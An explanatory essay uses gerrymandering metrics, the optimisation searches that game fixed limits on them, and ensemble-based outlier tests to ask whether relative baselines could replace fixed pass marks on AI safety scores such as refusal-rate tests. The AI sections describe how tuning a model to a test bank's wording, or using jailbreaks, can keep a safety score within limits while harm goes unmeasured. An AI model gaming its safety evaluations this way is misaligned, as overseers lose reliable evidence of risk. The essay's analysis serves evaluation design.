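# Can comparison with a reference distribution replace absolute thresholds on AI safety metrics?

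## The problem: a pass mark that can be optimised against

Regulators, courts and companies often use a score on some metric to decide whether something is acceptable. Usually they set a limit in advance, and any score within it passes. They could instead compare the score with the scores of many similar things that nobody has tried to bias. Mathematicians who study American electoral maps recommend comparison, because a computer can draw very lopsided maps whose scores stay within a fixed limit. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) also set fixed limits on safety scores, so the same weakness, and perhaps the same remedy, may apply to them.

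### Districts and seats

The US House of Representatives and many state legislatures fill their seats from single-member districts, where voters elect one representative. About every ten years, after the census, each state with more than one House seat draws a new district plan, or map, whose districts have roughly equal populations. States commonly add other criteria. The MIT Election Lab lists contiguity (each district is one unbroken shape), compactness, and keeping communities with common interests together. These rules still allow an enormous number of maps, and the same votes can produce very different legislatures depending on which map a state adopts.

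Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts to favour a party or group. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Gerrymandering Explained* describes two basic techniques. Cracking splits the disfavoured voters among several districts so that they are too few to win any of them. Packing concentrates them in as few districts as possible, where they win by overwhelming margins but have little influence elsewhere. Both parties use these tactics. The Hill's *Redistricting 101* cites Oregon, where Democrats spread Portland's very liberal voters over three districts. A party can benefit from cracking its own voters in this way, because a surplus in one city can carry the districts around it.

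Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each, and 200 people vote for party A and 300 for party B. If every district has the same split as the state, A gets 40 votes in each and wins no seats. A mapmaker working for A can instead pack B's supporters into two districts, 76 in one and 77 in the other, and crack the rest across the remaining three, 49 in each. A then wins those three districts by 51 to 49 and holds a majority of the seats with 40% of the vote.

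Seats won is therefore the natural choice of *underlying quantity*, meaning the thing the evaluator cares about. In *Bounds and Bugs*, DeFord and Veomett (2025) collect statements to this effect from political scientists and mathematicians, including one that a gerrymanderer cares about turnout and electoral responsiveness only where they help to win seats. They also concede that this choice leaves things out. Some mapmakers want to protect incumbents, or to build a lasting majority rather than the largest one possible. A lopsided count also doesn't prove manipulation by itself. Democrats holding all nine of Massachusetts's House seats is not extreme for that state, and can happen without manipulation, because its political geography makes a district with a Republican majority virtually impossible to draw.

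That dependence on place makes a bare seat count hard to judge, so analysts have proposed scores on which zero is meant to indicate a fair map. Each is a *proxy metric*, a measurable score used in place of the underlying quantity. One simple example is the mean-median difference, which is a party's median vote share across districts minus its mean share. On the gerrymandered map above, A's median share is 51% and its mean share is 40%, a difference of 11 points in A's favour. On the map where every district mirrors the state, the difference is zero, so the map looks perfectly fair even though A wins no seats.

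Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024) point out in *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* that such a score would let citizens check any map drawn by the party in power and give independent commissions a target. Legislators have liked the idea too. DeFord and Veomett quote a bill, passed by the US House in 2021, that would have ruled out a plan if modelling showed a partisan bias of more than one seat in states with up to 20 congressional districts, or more than two seats in larger states. The bill named the mean-median difference as one of the measures.

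### A safety metric for an AI model

An AI safety metric is a score from a test of a model, used as a proxy for the harm or harmful behaviour that would follow once people use the model. For example, the compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. To measure it, an evaluator writes a set of requests that the model should refuse, such as requests for help with a weapon, and counts how many it answers.

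Real pass marks on this metric exist. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, includes a reference assessment method in which testers draw at least 300 questions from a bank of questions that the model should refuse. The model has to refuse at least 95% of them, so it may answer up to 15 out of 300. The method also caps refusals of legitimate questions at 5%, so a provider can't pass with a model that refuses everything. The developer xAI (2025) set itself nearly the same limit in its December 2025 framework, an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries in biology and chemistry. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June 2026 no longer contains that figure.

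Here the underlying quantity is harm in deployment, which the question bank measures only indirectly. Users word their requests in ways that no bank anticipates, and some use jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on AI Lab Watch, objected that xAI had not specified whether its limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The omission matters a good deal because a model that answers almost no plain requests might still answer many that use a jailbreak.

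### Noise and pressure

A proxy metric can go wrong through noise or through pressure, and the two call for different cures.

Noise is the easier case because a longer test mostly fixes it. Suppose a model would comply with 6% of the requests in a very large pool, and the limit is 5%. On a random sample of 300 requests, it has a little over a one-in-four chance of complying with 15 or fewer and so passing by luck. With 3,000 requests, that chance drops to about 1%.

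Suppose that the developer has trained the model to refuse requests worded like those in the bank. The score falls, whether or not the model has become less useful to a malicious person who words requests differently. A longer test of the same kind doesn't help, because the errors now all favour a pass instead of scattering in both directions. This is optimisation pressure, and it can arise without bad faith. The Chinese standard suggests that providers keep a bank of risky test questions, optimise the model on it, and then test again. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it makes the test less reliable if the questions used for optimisation and testing overlap.

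Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem. Its best-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The economist Charles Goodhart had written in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that these regularities are real but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Similarly, compliance with plainly worded requests may well have tracked harm among models that nobody had trained on such requests.

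There is some dispute over whether noise alone can produce a case of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who admits everything that scores above a threshold, and they count ordinary noise as the first variant. High scores are partly due to luck, so the true quality of high scorers predictably falls short of their scores. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of that scheme, argues that this is not Goodhart's law, because the measure was always imperfect and is no worse at the top end; seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than shorter ones. The reply seems right for judging pass marks. A metric that is only noisy still sorts items in roughly the right order, and a limit on it still does some good. The trouble starts with the other mechanisms on Manheim and Garrabrant's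 list: selection pushes items into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds, the regulator's own intervention breaks that relationship, or an agent with different goals, such as a partisan mapmaker, exploits it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal (higher is better) and ξ is the error, and study the correlation between M and G among the items with the highest M. If G and ξ are both normally distributed, this correlation falls towards zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. If large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, and more common than equally large values of G, the correlation can turn negative, and raising M then makes G worse. They estimate that a metric with a correlation of 0.9 across all items may already be too inaccurate to select anything narrower than the top 49%.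 *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation stays useful where the goal has a heavier tail than the error. But a metric's good record on ordinary items is weak evidence of how well it works on items selected for their scores.

Such selection is common in redistricting. DeFord and Veomett cite a guide by Princeton researchers that urged Michigan's map-drawing commissioners to minimise the mean-median difference along with other scores, and they describe members of the public who argue for their own maps by citing scores from a website. Ratliff and colleagues used a computer search to increase one party's seats while keeping a metric within fixed bounds. For each of the four metrics they tried, the search found maps with an extreme seat count and an acceptable score.

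### Two kinds of test

Write x for the item under judgement, a map or a model, and m(x) for its score.

- An *absolute threshold* passes x if a ≤ m(x) ≤ b. The evaluator fixes a and b in advance, and they stay the same whatever other maps or models score.
- A *relative baseline* passes x if the rank of m(x) among m(Y₁), …, m(Yₙ) is not extreme, where the evaluator draws Y₁, …, Yₙ from a reference distribution.

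The *reference distribution* is the probability distribution of maps, models or behaviours that represents what is normal, and an *ensemble* is a large sample from it. For maps, a computer can build an ensemble by randomly redrawing district lines thousands of times, within the legal rules and without using voting data. An outlier test flags an item as extreme if scores like its own make up less than a stated share of the ensemble.

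Here are both tests at work on one invented set of scores. In this state geography happens to favour party B. The metric counts percentage points in favour of party A, and the fixed limit runs from −8 to +8. Twenty neutrally drawn maps score as follows:

−11.2, −10.1, −9.4, −8.7, −8.2, −7.8, −7.5, −7.1, −6.8, −6.6, −6.3, −6.0, −5.6, −5.1, −4.7, −4.2, −3.6, −2.9, −2.1, −0.8

An analyst adds a proposed map to the line, making 21 maps in order of score. The relative test flags the proposed map if its score is the lowest or the highest. If that map came from the same neutral process as the other twenty, it would be equally likely to land in any position, so the test would wrongly flag it 2 times in 21. With an ensemble of thousands, the analyst can use a far stricter cut-off.

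| Proposed map | Score | Absolute threshold (−8 to +8) | Place among 21 | Relative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −6.4 | passes | 11th | passes |
| Q | +3.0 | passes | 21st | flagged |
| R | −9.0 | fails | 4th | passes |
| S | +12.0 | fails | 21st | flagged |

The tests agree about P and S. Map Q scores close to zero and easily passes the fixed limit, yet none of the neutral maps scores above zero, and Q is more than nine points from the middle of the set. Map R fails the limit, although three neutral maps score even lower. The limit would reject five of the twenty neutral maps, which were drawn with no partisan purpose. The lopsided geography is plausible, since Ratliff and colleagues found that neutrally drawn maps of Pennsylvania's state house districts almost never had positive values on three of their metrics.

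Comparison with a reference distribution has a weakness that a fixed limit lacks. Suppose that twenty existing AI models comply with between 20% and 40% of harmful requests. A new model that complies with 30% would pass the comparison because it is typical, while a 5% limit would stop it. Ranking can identify an outlier, but it can't show that all the models are unsafe. This may be tolerable for maps, since a neutrally drawn map is arguably fair, or at least any unfairness in it is nobody's fault, but there is no similar reason to consider an average AI model safe.

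Both tests also use the same score. Someone able to steer m(x) into a fixed interval might learn to steer it into the middle of an ensemble, and whoever chooses the reference distribution chooses what counts as normal. Redistricting analysts can avoid the proxy by ranking maps by seats won, estimated from the votes in a past election, but an evaluator of an AI model cannot count the harm it will do before anyone has used it. Does the relative baseline avoid the problem that defeats the absolute threshold, and does the answer for maps also apply to AI models?

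## How optimised maps pass a fixed limit

The main evidence against fixed limits is the computer search that Ratliff and colleagues first described in 2024 and last revised in August 2025. The search got further with some of their four metrics than with others, depending a good deal on how each metric works.

### The four metrics

All four compare party A with party B, and a positive score is supposed to mean that the map favours A. In the gerrymandered five-district map from the previous section, A has 51% of the vote in three districts, and 24% and 23% in the two where the mapmaker packed B's supporters. A wins three of the five seats with 40% of the overall vote.

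The *mean-median difference* is A's median vote share minus its mean share, and it can range from −0.5 to 0.5. On this map it is 0.11. Its supporters interpret this to mean that if voters shifted by the same amount in every district, A could fall 11 points short of half the vote and still win the middle district.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015) proposed the *efficiency gap*, which counts wasted votes. A party's wasted votes are all its votes in districts it loses and any beyond half of the total in districts it wins.

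EG = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) / total votes

On the example map, A wastes one vote in each of its three wins and all 47 of its votes in the two districts it loses, for a total of 50. B wastes 49 votes in each of its three defeats and surpluses of 26 and 27 in its two wins, for a total of 200. The gap is (200 − 50) / 500 = 0.30. This metric also ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Plaintiffs relied on it in *Gill v. Whitford*, a Wisconsin case that reached the US Supreme Court.

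The *declination*, from Warrington's *Quantifying gerrymandering using the vote distribution* (2017), turns packing and cracking into an angle. An analyst lines up the districts from B's worst to B's best, spaces them evenly along a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, and plots B's vote share as the height. Let F be the average position of the districts that B lost, H the average position of those it won, and G the point on the 50% line where losses give way to wins. If B loses narrowly and wins by landslides, the line from F to G is nearly flat and the line from G to H is steep. The declination is the difference between the two slopes, measured as angles from the horizontal:

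δ = (angle of GH − angle of FG) / 90°

On the example map, the angles are about 53° and 2°, so δ is about 0.57. δ can range from −1 to 1 and is undefined when one party wins every seat.

None of these three metrics takes into account where the districts are. *The Geography and Election Outcome (GEO) Metric* (Campisi, Somersille and colleagues, 2022) adds that information. Its algorithm goes through the districts that a party lost, starting where the party is strongest in the surrounding area, and tries to bring each one up to exactly 50% by swapping vote share with its neighbours. A district that the party won can give away only its vote share above 55%. No district may give so much that it falls more than a standard deviation below the average for its neighbourhood. The party's GEO score is the number of lost districts that reach 50%, so a high score suggests that the map treats the party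 badly.

They give an example of two states with ten districts each and identical vote shares. In both, one party narrowly loses four districts with 46%. In one state each of these districts borders a safe win, and the party's GEO score is 3. In the other they lie together at the far end of the state, beyond two districts where the party has only 10%, and the metric indicates no advantage for either side. The efficiency gap is zero in both states. For their experiment, Ratliff and colleagues needed a single number centred on zero, so they used a *GEO ratio*:

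GEO ratio = (B's GEO score − A's GEO score) / number of districts

It ranges from −1 to 1. The metric's creators, who include the experiment's three authors, don't recommend the ratio as a standalone metric.

### The limits and the search

Stephanopoulos and McGhee proposed that courts presume a plan unconstitutional if its efficiency gap exceeded 8% for a state house or two seats for a congressional delegation, but only if the imbalance would probably last until the next redistricting. Ratliff and colleagues applied the 8% limit to every map and dropped the requirement that the imbalance be likely to last. For Texas's congressional map, 8% is more lenient than the original limit, because two of 36 seats is 5.6%. They also extrapolated the limit to other metrics to treat them all alike, using ±0.08 for the mean-median difference and ±0.16 for the declination and the GEO ratio, whose ranges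 are twice as wide. Fixed limits on the efficiency gap are still in use. *Computational Redistricting of Iowa's Congressional Districts* (2025), for example, takes a value outside ±7% as a sign that one party has an advantage.

Drawing maps at random rarely produces an extreme one. In *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*, Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020) searched for maps of Louisiana's 105-seat House with as many majority-Black districts as possible. Plaintiffs under the Voting Rights Act typically need to show that more such districts could exist. A random walk, which starts from one map and repeatedly redraws parts of it at random, averaged about 13 such districts and never exceeded 21, even in ten runs of 100,000 steps. Their method, short bursts, found maps with up to 33.

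Short bursts are a kind of *hill-climbing*, a search that repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that raise the target. Ratliff and colleagues used the method as follows:

1. Start from a map whose scores lie within the limits.
2. Take ten random steps. Each step merges two neighbouring districts and divides them again along a new line, subject to rules on population and contiguity.
3. Of the maps visited, keep the one on which the chosen party wins the most seats, using the votes from a past statewide election. If several tie, keep the latest.
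4. Take the next ten steps from that map, and carry on until the run has taken 5,000 steps.

A search that accepted only improvements would stop at the first map with no better neighbour. Within a burst, the walk can lose seats for a few steps and perhaps reach a better map. Returning to the best map after each burst keeps the walk from drifting towards ordinary ones. Cannon and colleagues found that burst length hardly mattered between 5 and 25 steps, though 10 did slightly better than the rest.

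Ratliff and colleagues searched for the best map for each party for the congressional delegation and both legislative chambers of six states: Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas. With 18 maps to draw for each of two parties, that makes 36 cases. For nearly every case, they ran the search ten times without a limit and ten more times for each metric, with the search restricted to maps that satisfied that metric's limit.

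The searches let the populations of state legislative districts deviate by up to 12% from the ideal, because they got stuck when held to the 10% that Supreme Court precedent allows. A legislature therefore couldn't enact some of these maps without changes. But the searches with and without limits followed the same population rules, so the comparison between them is fair.

### What the search found

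The table gives the most seats that the search found for each party on five of the 18 maps.

| Map (seats) | Party | No limit | Declination limit | Efficiency gap limit | GEO ratio limit | Mean-median limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, US House (36) | Democrats | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| | Republicans | 34 | 31 | 30 | 31 | 34 |
| Michigan, lower chamber (110) | Democrats | 59 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
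| | Republicans | 78 | 62 | 65 | 69 | 78 |
| Pennsylvania, lower chamber (203) | Democrats | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| | Republicans | 145 | 120 | 123 | 130 | 145 |
| Pennsylvania, upper chamber (50) | Democrats | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| | Republicans | 41 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 41 |
| Massachusetts, upper chamber (40) | Democrats | 40 | 40 | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| | Republicans | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

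These are the best maps found, and better ones may exist. In Michigan's lower chamber, the best map found for the Democrats with a limit gave them one more seat than the best found without one, which would be impossible if the search had been exhaustive. The same thing happened in two other cases, also by one seat.

In Texas, the limits on the declination, efficiency gap and GEO ratio lowered the Democratic maximum from 16 seats to 13, and the Republican maximum from 34 to 30 or 31. The mean-median limit lowered neither. Results in the other states were similar. The declination limit lowered the maximum in 29 of the 34 cases where the search could apply it, the efficiency gap limit in 26 of 32, and the GEO limit in 26 of 36. The mean-median limit lowered it in one of 36 cases, by one seat.

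So three of the four limits usually did restrain the mapmaker. Ratliff and colleagues still conclude that all four metrics can be gamed, because they call a metric gameable if even one map reaches the maximum for its state while the score stays within the limit. That standard is reasonable for showing that a pass guarantees nothing, but it doesn't show that the limits are useless.

The range of results that the limits still allowed may be more informative. In Michigan's lower chamber, a mapmaker who stayed within the declination limit could use the same votes to give the Democrats 60 of the 110 seats or the Republicans 62. The limit lowered the Republican maximum by 16 seats, but the mapmaker could still decide which party controlled the chamber.

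The most striking cases are Pennsylvania's two chambers. In each, Ratliff and colleagues found single maps that reached the Democratic maximum with all four metrics within bounds, so requiring maps to pass all four tests would not have lowered that maximum. In the lower chamber, however, the maximum was only 98 of 203 seats (48%), in a state they class as leaning towards neither party. That map is extreme compared with what Pennsylvania's geography makes likely, but someone who expects seats to be roughly proportional to votes would see nothing wrong with it.

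In the same chamber, the declination, efficiency gap and GEO limits lowered the Republican maximum by between 15 and 25 seats. Ratliff and colleagues suspect that geography explains the difference. Democrats tend to win cities by overwhelming margins, while Republicans win rural areas by smaller ones, so even a map drawn with no partisan purpose often wastes more Democratic votes. A limit centred on zero then constrains a Republican mapmaker more than a Democratic one. Massachusetts, where Republican support is unusually weak in rural areas, was the only state where limits other than the mean-median often left the Republican maximum unchanged.

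Requiring several metrics to agree also has a drawback, because they often disagree. *Assessing Gerrymandering After the 2020 Census* (2025) applied a range of proposed methods to the congressional maps of 37 states. The methods agreed that four maps were gerrymanders and that 12 were not, and gave mixed results for the other 21.

### Seats that the efficiency gap leaves free

Much of the efficiency gap's performance in Texas follows from arithmetic. Let V be A's share of the vote and S its share of the seats, and suppose that turnout is the same in every district. Each district that A wins uses up half a district's worth of its votes, and A wastes all the rest. A's wasted votes, as a share of the total, are therefore V − S/2, and B's are (1 − V) − (1 − S)/2. Subtracting the first from the second gives

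EG = (S − ½) − 2(V − ½)

Once the votes are fixed, the efficiency gap depends only on the number of seats each party wins. A limit of ±0.08 therefore permits a range of seat shares 16 percentage points wide, or about 5.8 of Texas's 36 seats. A mapmaker can aim for the top of this range without disguising anything. The range is also not centred on proportional representation. As *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) notes, a gap of zero generally includes a seat bonus for the winner, so a party with 60% of the vote would need 70% of the seats to score zero.

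The search in Texas found a wider band than the formula predicts. With the efficiency gap within its limit, the Democrats could win as few as six seats or as many as 13, a spread of seven. The formula predicts a band 5.8 seats wide, which allows a spread of at most five whole seats.

Unequal turnout probably accounts for the difference. Veomett (2018), in *The Efficiency Gap, Voter Turnout, and the Efficiency Principle*, derives a formula for the general case:

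EG = (S − ½) − 2(V − ½) + S(1 − S)(1 − ρ) / (S(1 − ρ) + ρ)

Here ρ is the average turnout in the districts A lost, divided by the average in those it won. If the two averages are equal, the last term disappears. In the 2016 congressional elections in Texas, turnout was about 1.475 times as high in Republican districts as in Democratic ones. With that ratio, moving from six Democratic seats to 13 changes the efficiency gap by just under 0.16, so the whole range fits within the limit. The close match is partly coincidence, because the search used votes from a 2014 Senate race and the ratio varies from map to map.

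Differences in turnout can also hide a change in seats completely. Veomett constructs two elections in a state with ten districts where each party gets half of the vote. Party A wins five seats in the first election and six in the second, but the efficiency gap is zero both times because turnout in the second is 50% higher in the districts that A loses. Texas had a similar turnout ratio, near 1.5. With larger differences in turnout, a party can win nine of the ten seats on 27% of the vote and still score zero, though no real election looks like that.

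### How a map scores zero on the mean-median difference

Suppose that A has 52% of the vote in each of five districts and so wins all five seats. Its median and mean vote shares are both 52%, so the mean-median difference is zero. The efficiency gap is 0.46, far outside the limit. The declination is undefined because B wins no seats. The GEO ratio is also zero, because A has no lost districts to improve and B has no district with support to spare for its neighbours.

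With equal turnout, the statewide vote determines the mean, and the median depends only on the middle district or the middle two. A mapmaker who keeps the middle close to the mean is free to arrange the other districts in many ways. DeFord and Veomett worked out how much freedom that is. For a party with more than half of the seats and between a quarter and three quarters of the vote, they prove that some set of district results produces any mean-median difference in the range

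½ − V < MM < min(1 − V, V − S + ½)

A party with 60% of the vote, for example, can therefore score zero with any number of seats from just over half to all of them. Once S is large enough for the second term to be the smaller one, the upper bound also falls as S rises, so a party that wins more seats has a lower maximum score.

One of their examples has ten districts and a party with half the vote. If the party gets 1% in four districts and about 82.7% in the other six, it wins six seats and scores 0.33. If it gets 1% in one district and about 55.4% in the other nine, it wins nine seats and scores 0.05. A limit of ±0.08 would reject the six-seat map and pass the nine-seat map.

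If a party has less than 42% of the vote, the lower bound, ½ − V, is more than 0.08, so with equal turnout no map that gives the party most of the seats can pass. The gerrymandered five-district map fails for this reason. The limit thus prevents some cases of minority rule, but it does little to stop a party with half of the vote or more from winning nearly all the seats.

Constructed elections might be unlike real ones, so DeFord and Veomett also ran the short-burst search on 18 maps. More extreme seat counts did not go with more extreme mean-median scores on any of them. They used the same six states and the same code as Ratliff and colleagues, and Veomett co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent confirmation. Still, the pattern in Texas is hard to dismiss, because every map from the unrestricted search for Democratic seats passed the mean-median limit, and a score of about −0.003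 occurred with anything from eight to 16 Democratic seats.

DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2021) had already found similar problems using a different approach in *Implementing partisan symmetry*. The mean-median difference belongs to a family of metrics based on partisan symmetry, the idea that each party should win the same number of seats from the same share of the vote. DeFord and colleagues proved that, under the usual assumption of a uniform swing, a map scores perfectly on the whole family exactly when its district vote shares are symmetric around their centre. Shares of 37%, 47%, 57% and 67% meet this condition, but changing the 67% to 60% breaks the symmetry. The condition restricts how the shares are spaced but not how many of them are above 50%.

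They describe how to hide a gerrymander from symmetry metrics. Suppose a party has 53% of the statewide vote, and turnout in the districts it wins is 80% of turnout in the districts it loses. The mapmaker gives the party 26% of the vote in three districts, 55% in four and 84% in three. The party wins seven of the ten seats, none of them close, and every symmetry metric is perfect. The efficiency gap would be about 0.09, just over the limit, so a second metric would have helped a little here. On real votes from North Carolina, where Republicans had 53%, a random walk found maps with nearly perfect symmetry that gave Republicans 11 of 13 seats.

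The metric can also indicate a gerrymander by the wrong party. In Utah, a voter initiative had made partisan symmetry a criterion for judging plans. Republicans averaged about 71.6% across the state's four congressional districts in the votes that DeFord and colleagues used. Suppose Democrats win one district, where Republicans have 49%, and Republicans have 78%, 79% and 80.2% in the others. The Republican median is 78.5%, about seven points above the mean, so the metric indicates a Republican gerrymander, even though one seat is the most that Democrats could realistically win. In a sample of 100,000 maps, the metric gave this result for all 5,734 with a Democratic seat.

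In defence of symmetry, *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems* replies that fairness depends on future elections, so exact results about one set of votes don't bear on whether a measure is useful. DeFord and colleagues had already accepted that someone can coherently value symmetry without expecting it to limit seat counts. The objection may well protect symmetry as an ideal of fairness, but it gives much less support to a pass mark on a score calculated from one past election, which is how map-drawing websites and commissions tend to use these metrics.

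### Would tighter limits work?

One could object that the limits of ±0.08 and ±0.16 were too generous, and Ratliff and colleagues partly agree. Maps with more extreme seat counts did have more extreme scores on the declination, efficiency gap and GEO ratio, so tighter limits would exclude more of these maps. In Texas, every map they found with 14 or more Democratic seats was already outside the declination limit.

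Tightening the limit on the mean-median difference doesn't help and can do harm. In DeFord and colleagues' Texas sample, maps with at least 28 Republican seats out of 36 were more than twice as common among maps with a score close to zero as in the whole sample. In Utah, keeping the score close to zero would guarantee the Republicans all four seats.

The other metrics have a different problem, which is that neutral maps don't normally score zero. When Ratliff and colleagues drew 20,000 maps for each legislative body without any partisan aim, the efficiency gaps for Texas's congressional maps ranged from about −0.1 to 0.075, with positive values favouring the Democrats. In Pennsylvania's lower chamber, where neutral maps almost never score above zero, a limit of ±0.03 would reject many of them for favouring Republicans but pass a map that favours Democrats more than nearly all of them do.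 *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) found the opposite lean in New Hampshire, where neutral maps for the Executive Council slightly favour the Democrats on the mean-median difference.

Turnout also changes the normal score. Veomett calculates that, with the Texas turnout ratio of 1.475, the efficiency gap would be zero only if Democrats won about 60% of the seats with half of the vote. She warns against using any fixed cut-off, such as 0.08, and against comparing values between states or periods.

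Fixed limits also cause problems in states with few seats, because seats come in whole numbers. With equal turnout, one seat in a five-seat state changes the efficiency gap by 0.20, which is more than the full width of a ±0.08 limit, so there may be no map that passes. Ratliff and colleagues had to leave the efficiency gap out of their congressional tests for Oklahoma, with five seats, and Massachusetts, with nine, because none of 5,000 random maps of either state fell within the limit. A limit of ±0.02 is certain to allow at least one seat count only in states with 25 or more seats. In 2016, only California, Texas, Florida and New York had that many US House seats.

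Legislators could instead set a separate limit for each state and each party. A court might object to treating the parties differently, though the difference would only reflect where their voters live. A stronger, practical objection is that someone would have to draw a large sample of neutral maps of each state to find out which scores are normal there, and the main appeal of a single score was avoiding this work. Anyone who has such a sample can skip the metric and check directly whether a proposed map gives one party an unusual number of seats.

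## How a reference ensemble is built and what an outlier test shows

No computer can list every legal map of a state, so analysts work with a random sample. In Minnesota, for example, each state senate district has to consist of two house districts, and *Recombination* (DeFord, Duchin and Solomon, 2019) reports that there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ ways just to pair up the existing house districts. Many analysts now draw the sample with the method introduced in that paper, recombination (ReCom).

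### One ReCom step

ReCom treats a state as a network. Each node is a small unit with a known population, such as a precinct or a census block, and a link joins any two units that share a border. The method is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next map depends only on the current one. A single step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random link that crosses a district boundary, and merge the two districts on either side of it. Pairs with a long shared border have a better chance of merging.
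2. Draw a random spanning tree of the merged region. This is a set of links that connects every unit without forming a loop.
3. Look for a link in the tree whose removal would leave two parts of nearly equal population. Removing one link from a tree always leaves two connected pieces, so both new districts are sure to be contiguous.
4. If no link works, discard the tree and draw another. If several work, choose one of them at random.
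5. Check the new map against any other rules. Accept it if it complies, and otherwise go back to the old map and try again.

To build an ensemble, an analyst lets the walk continue with no partisan preference and records the maps along the way. The search for extreme maps in the previous section used the same kind of step but kept returning to the best map it had found.

Suppose the merged region has eight precincts of equal population, in two rows of four. It has 56 spanning trees. The computer would discard 12 of them because removing a single link never leaves two groups of four precincts. Among the other 44 trees, 32 split the region into two square blocks, four split it into two long rows, and eight split it into two L-shaped districts. The L-shaped districts can be drawn in two ways, with four trees for each. A successful step therefore produces the square blocks 73% of the time.

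Square blocks are so common because compact shapes have more spanning trees than stringy ones. A square of four precincts has four trees, while a row of four has only one. The difference is much larger on large maps. DeFord and colleagues compare two ways of halving a 50 × 50 grid. The split with a tidy boundary corresponds to roughly 10¹²¹⁰ trees, and the one with a long, winding boundary to roughly 10²⁸².

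### Legal rules and the choice of distribution

Some legal rules are easy to build into this procedure. The tolerance in step 3 enforces population balance, and leaving election results out of the program satisfies a ban on using partisan data. The tolerance is often looser than the legal limit. Real congressional districts tend to have almost identical populations, but DeFord and colleagues consider an ensemble with deviations of up to 1% a good comparison, because a mapmaker could usually remove such differences by moving a few census blocks.

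Other rules need interpretation. Most states require compact districts but very few try to define compactness, so DeFord and colleagues count the links that cross district boundaries. There is no agreed way to measure how well a map keeps counties and towns together. For the Voting Rights Act, DeFord and colleagues suggest comparing only with maps that have at least as many districts with a substantial minority share as the previous map. They call the legal test itself extraordinarily difficult to model. Experts also disagree about which criteria belong in the program.

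Even with a complete set of rules, the analyst still has to decide how likely each legal map should be in the reference distribution. If a chain can reach every legal map and runs for long enough, the share of time it spends on each one generally settles to a fixed value, whatever the starting map. These shares make up the chain's stationary distribution, and they depend on the probabilities of moving from one map to another.

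A sample that gives every legal map the same probability would be a poor standard for judging a real map, because the vast majority of contiguous maps have wildly contorted boundaries that no legislature draws. Researchers can aim for such a sample with an older kind of chain, which moves a single unit from one district to another at each step. When DeFord and colleagues ran a simple chain of this type on Arkansas, more than 90% of the units ended up on the edge of a district, compared with under 20% on the starting map.

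The other main sampler makes the choice explicit. McCartan and Imai (2020), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Sampling Balanced and Compact Redistricting Plans*, build many maps in parallel, each from scratch. Their algorithm splits off one district at a time by drawing a spanning tree and removing a link, and it uses weights to correct the sample towards a stated target. Among contiguous maps within the population limit, the target probability of a map ξ is

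π(ξ) ∝ exp(−J(ξ)) × τ(ξ)^ρ

Here τ(ξ) is the number of ways to choose one spanning tree for each district, so it is larger for compact maps. The analyst sets ρ to control how much compactness counts, and chooses a penalty J that is small for maps that meet any other preferences, such as keeping counties whole. With ρ = 0 and no penalty, every map is equally likely.

In the example with eight precincts, these choices give very different probabilities:

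| Division | Equal probabilities (ρ = 0) | ReCom | Weighted by trees (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two square blocks | 25% | 73% | 84% |
| Two long rows | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| First L-shaped division | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| Second L-shaped division | 25% | 9% | 5% |

Suppose party A has 52% of the vote in every precinct of the top row and 40% in every precinct of the bottom row. Party A wins a seat only if the districts are the two long rows. The voters and the legal rules are the same under all three distributions, but the probability of that result is 25%, 9% or 5%, depending on the distribution. An analyst who flags anything rarer than 10% would therefore flag it under two of the distributions and pass it under the third.

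Real cases seem to be less sensitive than this. In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina*, Herschlag, Kang and colleagues (2019) accept that no single distribution is correct, but in their experience most reasonable choices identify the same maps as outliers. They drew about 66,500 maps of the state's 13 congressional districts and recounted past votes on each. The legislature's 2012 and 2016 maps both gave numbers of elected Democrats that occurred in less than 0.3% of the sample with the 2012 votes and less than 1.1% with the 2016 votes. The result under a map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges occurred in 33.5% and 30% of the sample, respectively. The judges' map is a useful check because an ensemble that flagged every map drawn by people would be useless for detecting gerrymanders.

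### Turning a rank into a probability

To measure how unusual a proposed map is, let n be the number of maps in the ensemble and r the number that score at least as extremely as the proposed one. The rank p-value is

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

Adding one to both r and n counts the proposed map itself, so p is never zero. For map Q in the first section, r = 0 and n = 20, so p is 1/21, or about 0.05. With 20,000 maps, the smallest possible p is about 0.00005. An analyst who would flag a map at either end of the distribution has to double p.

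The formula requires the n + 1 maps to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Each map is then equally likely to hold any rank. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive maps in a random walk are not, because each shares most of its districts with the one before.

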